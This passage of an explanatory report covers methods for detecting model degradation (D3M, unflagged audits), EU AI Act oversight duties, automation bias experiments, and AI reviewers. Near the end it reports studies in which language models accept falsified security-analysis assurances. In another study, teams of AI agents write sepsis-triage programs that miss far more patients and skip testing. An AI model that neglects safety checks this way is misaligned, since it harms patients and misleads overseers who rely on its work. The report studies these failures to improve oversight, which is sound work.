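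For three of the four classifiers, the program perfectly separated old prompts from new ones, so no earlier example seemed to resemble the new prompts. The system therefore gave every earlier example the same minimum weight and adjusted almost nothing. With Llama Guard 3 and rephrased harmful requests, the prediction sets contained the right label 17.5% of the time without the adjustment and 19% with it. Yet the effective sample size, a common measure of whether the weights are usable, was at its maximum, which would normally be reassuring. For Llama Guard 3 on a different change in the prompts, reducing the classifier's features to 32 numbers raised the rate from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not measure whether this also helped with the other changes.

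### Detecting worse predictions without labels

A change in scores may be harmless, and staff usually don't know the correct answers soon enough to check. Nguyen and colleagues designed a method, D3M, to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model's predictions worse.

D3M trains the model's last layer to represent a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. For each batch of *m* inputs, it draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range. It then counts how often each set disagrees with the model's main predictions and keeps the highest rate:

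φ = max_k (number of inputs where alternative k disagrees) / m

The developers first calculate φ for many batches of familiar inputs. After deployment, D3M raises an alarm if φ for a new batch is higher than for, say, 90% of the familiar batches. A φ this high means that the alternatives disagree unusually often. The training data therefore did not determine how to classify the new inputs, and the model's predictions may be wrong.

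The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm on three changes known to reduce accuracy, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%.

| Change | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| New photographs resembling the CIFAR-10 collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

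Results on the heart records varied greatly between repetitions, which may explain the drop from 38% to 25%. An earlier method, Detectron, did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and further training during use. D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

D3M assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, the model may make more mistakes even though its inputs, and therefore φ, haven't changed. D3M also depends on a well-trained model. If the alternatives already disagree with the model at least as much on familiar inputs as on new ones, more data won't help, and the detection rate stays about as low as the false alarm rate. D3M varies only the last layer, so the alternatives may all agree on a wrong answer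 if the features beneath that layer don't distinguish the new inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove that a rise in disagreement means worse predictions, provided that the change in the inputs is limited. But no real change can meet the proof's conditions. For example, if the change alters the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points, disagreement can rise by at most 10 points, but the proof requires a rise of at least 20. The evidence that an alarm indicates worse predictions therefore comes from the experiments.

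### Auditing cases that got no warning

An unflagged audit, a random check of inputs that got no warning, measures the detector's misses more directly. Medical laboratories have long audited human readers in a similar way. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the gynaecological slides that each screener has read as negative. The sample must be random and include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer.

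The main difficulty is that misses are rare. In the running example, about 0.11% of unflagged inputs were novel when sensitivity was 90%, and about 0.74% were after sensitivity fell to 30%. If a fraction *p* of unflagged inputs are misses, the chance that a random sample of *n* unflagged inputs contains no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses the unrounded rates.

| Sample size | Expected misses at 0.11% | Expected misses at 0.74% | Chance of finding none at 0.11% | Chance of finding none at 0.74% |
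|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 73% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 35% | 0.06% |

An audit of 300 inputs that finds no misses is only modest evidence that the detector still works. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/n. For 300 cases the bound is about 1%, which is the share of novel inputs the hospital would have with no detector at all, so the audit would barely rule out a detector that catches nothing.

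A sample of 1,000 is much more useful. If staff investigate whenever they find four or more misses, they will investigate about 2% of the time when the detector is working as before and about 94% of the time when its sensitivity has fallen to 30%. At two minutes per input, this audit would take about 33 hours. A hospital could spread the work over several months, but would then discover faults later. Checking extra cases from high-risk groups may find more misses per hour, but staff would overestimate the overall miss rate if they combined these cases with the random sample.

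These figures assume that the auditors recognise every miss. If they overlook 60% of them, as people did with unflagged problems in the running example, they will find only about three of the seven expected misses in a sample of 1,000, and the upper bound after a clean audit of 300 will rise from 1% to 2.5%. Auditors who see only the image and model answer that the original reader saw may repeat that reader's mistake. They are more likely to find misses if they can also see the patient's age, the scanner's records and any later diagnosis.

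## Human oversight: rules, training and review procedures

Audits and warnings help only if the person who sees them recognises the problem. European law now requires human oversight of many AI systems and identifies automation bias as a risk to guard against. It gives little guidance on how to do this, and researchers have tested only a few of the possible measures.

### What the AI Act requires

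The EU's AI Act sets special rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and many medical devices. The current text of *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

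That description fits commission errors better than omission errors, because a detector that gives no warning has arguably produced no output. The duty to let overseers watch for malfunctions and unexpected performance comes closer to covering silent failures.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

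Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Separate confirmation is sensible because Skitka's students missed about as many events that the automation didn't flag when they shared the task in pairs as when they worked alone.

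None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment. Systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

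### How far the awareness rule reaches

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will try to satisfy Article 14 with a paragraph about automation bias in the user manual. They argue that this would not be enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view the provider's measures must make the bias less likely.

They also find that the Act's duties don't match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only among the provider's duties, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. They therefore interpret Article 26 as requiring deployers to address the bias too.

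Either duty would be hard to enforce. No one can tell from a single wrong decision whether automation bias caused it, and recreating a workplace as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as time stamps that suggest an overseer was not paying attention.

In some cases, nobody can say what the right decision was. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness limit of 80%. The overseer may still judge the selection fair because the difference is one person. A court would then struggle to decide whether the overseer had relied too much on the system or simply disagreed with the provider's limit.

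The rule could also encourage providers to make overseers too doubtful. Constant warnings that a system's output may be wrong would protect its provider from complaints about automation bias, but the deployer and the people affected would suffer when overseers rejected correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to distrust it.

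Some systems may avoid Article 14 because their providers can decide that they are not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias could turn that review into a formality. EU data protection law may cover some of these cases, because it restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a machine's score, even when a person formally makes it.

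### Whether mandatory oversight can do harm

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect. According to Green, requiring them to try gives a flawed system legitimacy without correcting its flaws, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green says an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the algorithm.

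The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". The Tempe crash fits Green's argument fairly well, since investigators named the human overseer's distraction as the probable cause.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after providers meet the other requirements for high-risk systems. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that oversight must be effective, having an overseer in name only would also break the law, and Green's objection would apply mainly to weak enforcement. In an earlier paper, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but proposes designing institutions to allow for this, as democracies do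 with officials.

These replies work only if somebody knows how to make oversight effective. Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable here, because the measures organisations are most likely to adopt have had mixed results in experiments.

### Training and accountability

Teaching people about automation bias matches Article 14's wording more closely than any other measure. In Skitka's crew experiment, a lesson about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors, possibly because a wrong instruction prompts people to apply the lesson and they have no such prompt when a warning is missing.

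A longer course may not solve the problem either. Faulty advice from ChatGPT misled doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation bias errors, including omission errors, when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers attributed omission errors to declining vigilance. Expecting to have to explain a mistake could plausibly keep people more vigilant.

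Holding staff accountable takes little extra time, but it may have less effect at work than in a short experiment, because people often don't learn what they missed. A hospital that checks only how staff respond to warnings gives them no reason to examine cases without warnings, so its reviews would need to include some of those cases.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Another measure, mentioned earlier for mammogram readers, is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 participants, tested this procedure and two others meant to make people think. Together, the procedures reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests staff might look for ways around them.

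The procedure could help when a novelty detector misses something. If a doctor's own reading differs from the model's, the disagreement is a reason to look again, even without a warning. The procedure will help less with images that are hard for both the doctor and the model, and the AI saves little time because the doctor has to read every case in full.

Deciding first may also make people too attached to their own answers. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), every participant judged whether a hotel review was genuine before seeing an AI's opinion. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer only 31% of the time. Their final answers were 64% accurate, but would have been 80% accurate if they had always followed the AI. Since nobody saw the AI's opinion first, the experiment can't show how much deciding first contributed to these results.

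### Practice on the system's failures

That experiment mainly tested whether practice at finding an AI's mistakes would teach people when to trust it. The 234 participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight more and then judged another ten. In the middle stage, 177 of them "debugged" the AI. They corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, said whether its answer was right, and immediately learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

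| Debugging groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Adopted the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The participants relied on the AI less but did not get better at recognising its mistakes. Only the fall in accuracy was clearly significant, and the changes did not differ significantly from those in the group without debugging. Fatigue could therefore explain some of the decline, especially as the whole session averaged 51 minutes instead of the expected 30.

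He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off. The choice of practice cases may have made this worse. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others, so the practice made it look less accurate than it was. Participants had already underestimated it before the practice, guessing that it had got about six of the first ten reviews right when it had got eight.

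Practice with failures seemed to make people check more in the life-support experiments described earlier, where they could verify the aid's diagnosis from readings on the screen. Hotel reviews have no such readings. Practice may therefore work better when it teaches a specific check than when it shows only that the system can fail.

### Dividing cases between people and machines

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose which cases go to people and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true, with a search link and, in most versions, an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely each statement was to be true. The economists had calibrated the estimates, so that about 70% of statements rated 70% likely to be true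 were true.

If the estimate is *x*, the AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the estimate for every statement, which let the economists measure V(x), the chance that a person who sees *x* answers correctly. A person should get the case when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 50%. When it was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following the AI. The best rule gave people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, which were a little under half of the total.

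A second stage tested this rule and several alternatives on new participants.

| Procedure | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| Divided, and people see the estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 s |
| Divided, and people don't see the estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 s |

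Dividing 100 statements between people and the AI reduced the human work from about 74 minutes to 33 and gave two or three more correct answers. Showing people the AI's estimates for their share of the statements made no significant difference, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work.

People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. This overconfidence is the opposite of automation bias, but participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure.

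Better AI changes the result. The economists used the first-stage measurements to predict how people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The AI alone was right 86.4% of the time. Predicted accuracy was 83.0% if people reviewed every statement and 86.7% if they judged only the 13.9% of statements on which they were expected to do better than the AI. A rule requiring a person to decide every case could therefore make decisions worse, although the prediction assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

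The method's division relies on calibrated estimates, but a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. The economists note that a designer can recalibrate an AI as its inputs slowly change, though this requires correct answers for recent cases.

If a hospital had staff review only the cases that a novelty score flagged, it would be relying completely on the absence of a warning to clear the rest. Staff would see unflagged cases only in an audit. In the running example, the overall miss rate would then rise from 14.5% to 71.5% if the detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 30%. Screening in the Swedish MASAI trial was more cautious, because one radiologist still read every mammogram with a low score.

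### Language models that check a tool's findings

Organisations can also have an AI do the reviewing. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis program. The notes list the safety checks the code contains and those that seem to be missing. The researchers took pairs of real functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and falsified some of the notes, listing either a missing check as present (a *false assurance*) or an existing check as missing (a *false alarm*). The models could detect either error by reading the code.

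The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws in one set of functions when given true notes about the relevant lines, but 64% when given false assurances. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The alarm led it to look for the check, which it usually found.

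Comparing false assurances with true notes may exaggerate the harm the false assurances did, because the true notes often pointed to the missing check, so a model given a false assurance also lost a correct hint. True notes about the relevant lines improved deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, although that gain was not statistically significant. The false assurances may therefore have left it only slightly worse off than having no notes.

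The models seemed able to check assurances but often did not. During its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of false alarms but 28% of false assurances. When asked separately to check each claim, it rejected 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. The pattern is common, but one model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

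Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, an increase that could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help.

A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then reviewed the function with a list of the claims it had rejected. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant. The extra step doubles the number of model calls.

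The researchers also had deepseek-chat decide before seeing the notes. Deciding first made true notes slightly more useful, but it improved detection under false assurances by only about 5 points, less than the separate check did on the same functions.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, they had to write a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, with a sensitivity of at least 95% and an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data provided made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

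The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. Their sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points lower with two other models, and 1 to 5 points lower with the two weakest. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

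Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents were 24 points more sensitive than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

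This may overstate the role of responsibility. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each program's final sensitivity. It had to support every judgement with a quotation, but access to the result could still have influenced what it looked for. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

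In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this restored the sensitivity of single agents. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably.

### Which findings carry over from people

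Some of these results closely resemble those from people. General advice to be sceptical did not improve people's judgement of an AI whose advice had got worse, and prompt instructions did not reliably make language models check false assurances. Adding a second person did not reduce errors among Skitka's students, and reviewers did little to help the AI teams. Clear responsibility for the result helped both people and AI systems.

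People and models differed more in their response to false alarms. The students in Skitka's study often followed the monitor's wrong instructions, whereas several of the language models became more accurate after a false alarm. The models had the relevant code in front of them and no competing task, so the difference may come as much from the conditions as from whether the reviewer was a person or a model.

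In the running example, a person would need about 31 hours to find one novel input among the unflagged ones. An organisation could instead have a model examine all of them, if it was willing to pay for the computing and the model could recognise the problem. But a reviewer based on the same model as the system it checks may well miss the same inputs, just as people and detection tools tend to miss the same difficult cancers. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, all the agents in each team used the same model, so it did not test whether mixing models would help.

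Neither study tested how an AI reviewer responds when a detector raises no warning. The false assurances in Liu and Gao's study were explicit statements that a model could check one by one, but a missing warning contains no claim to check. Before using an AI to review unflagged cases, an organisation would have to test it on cases the detector is known to have missed, with and without access to the detector's result.
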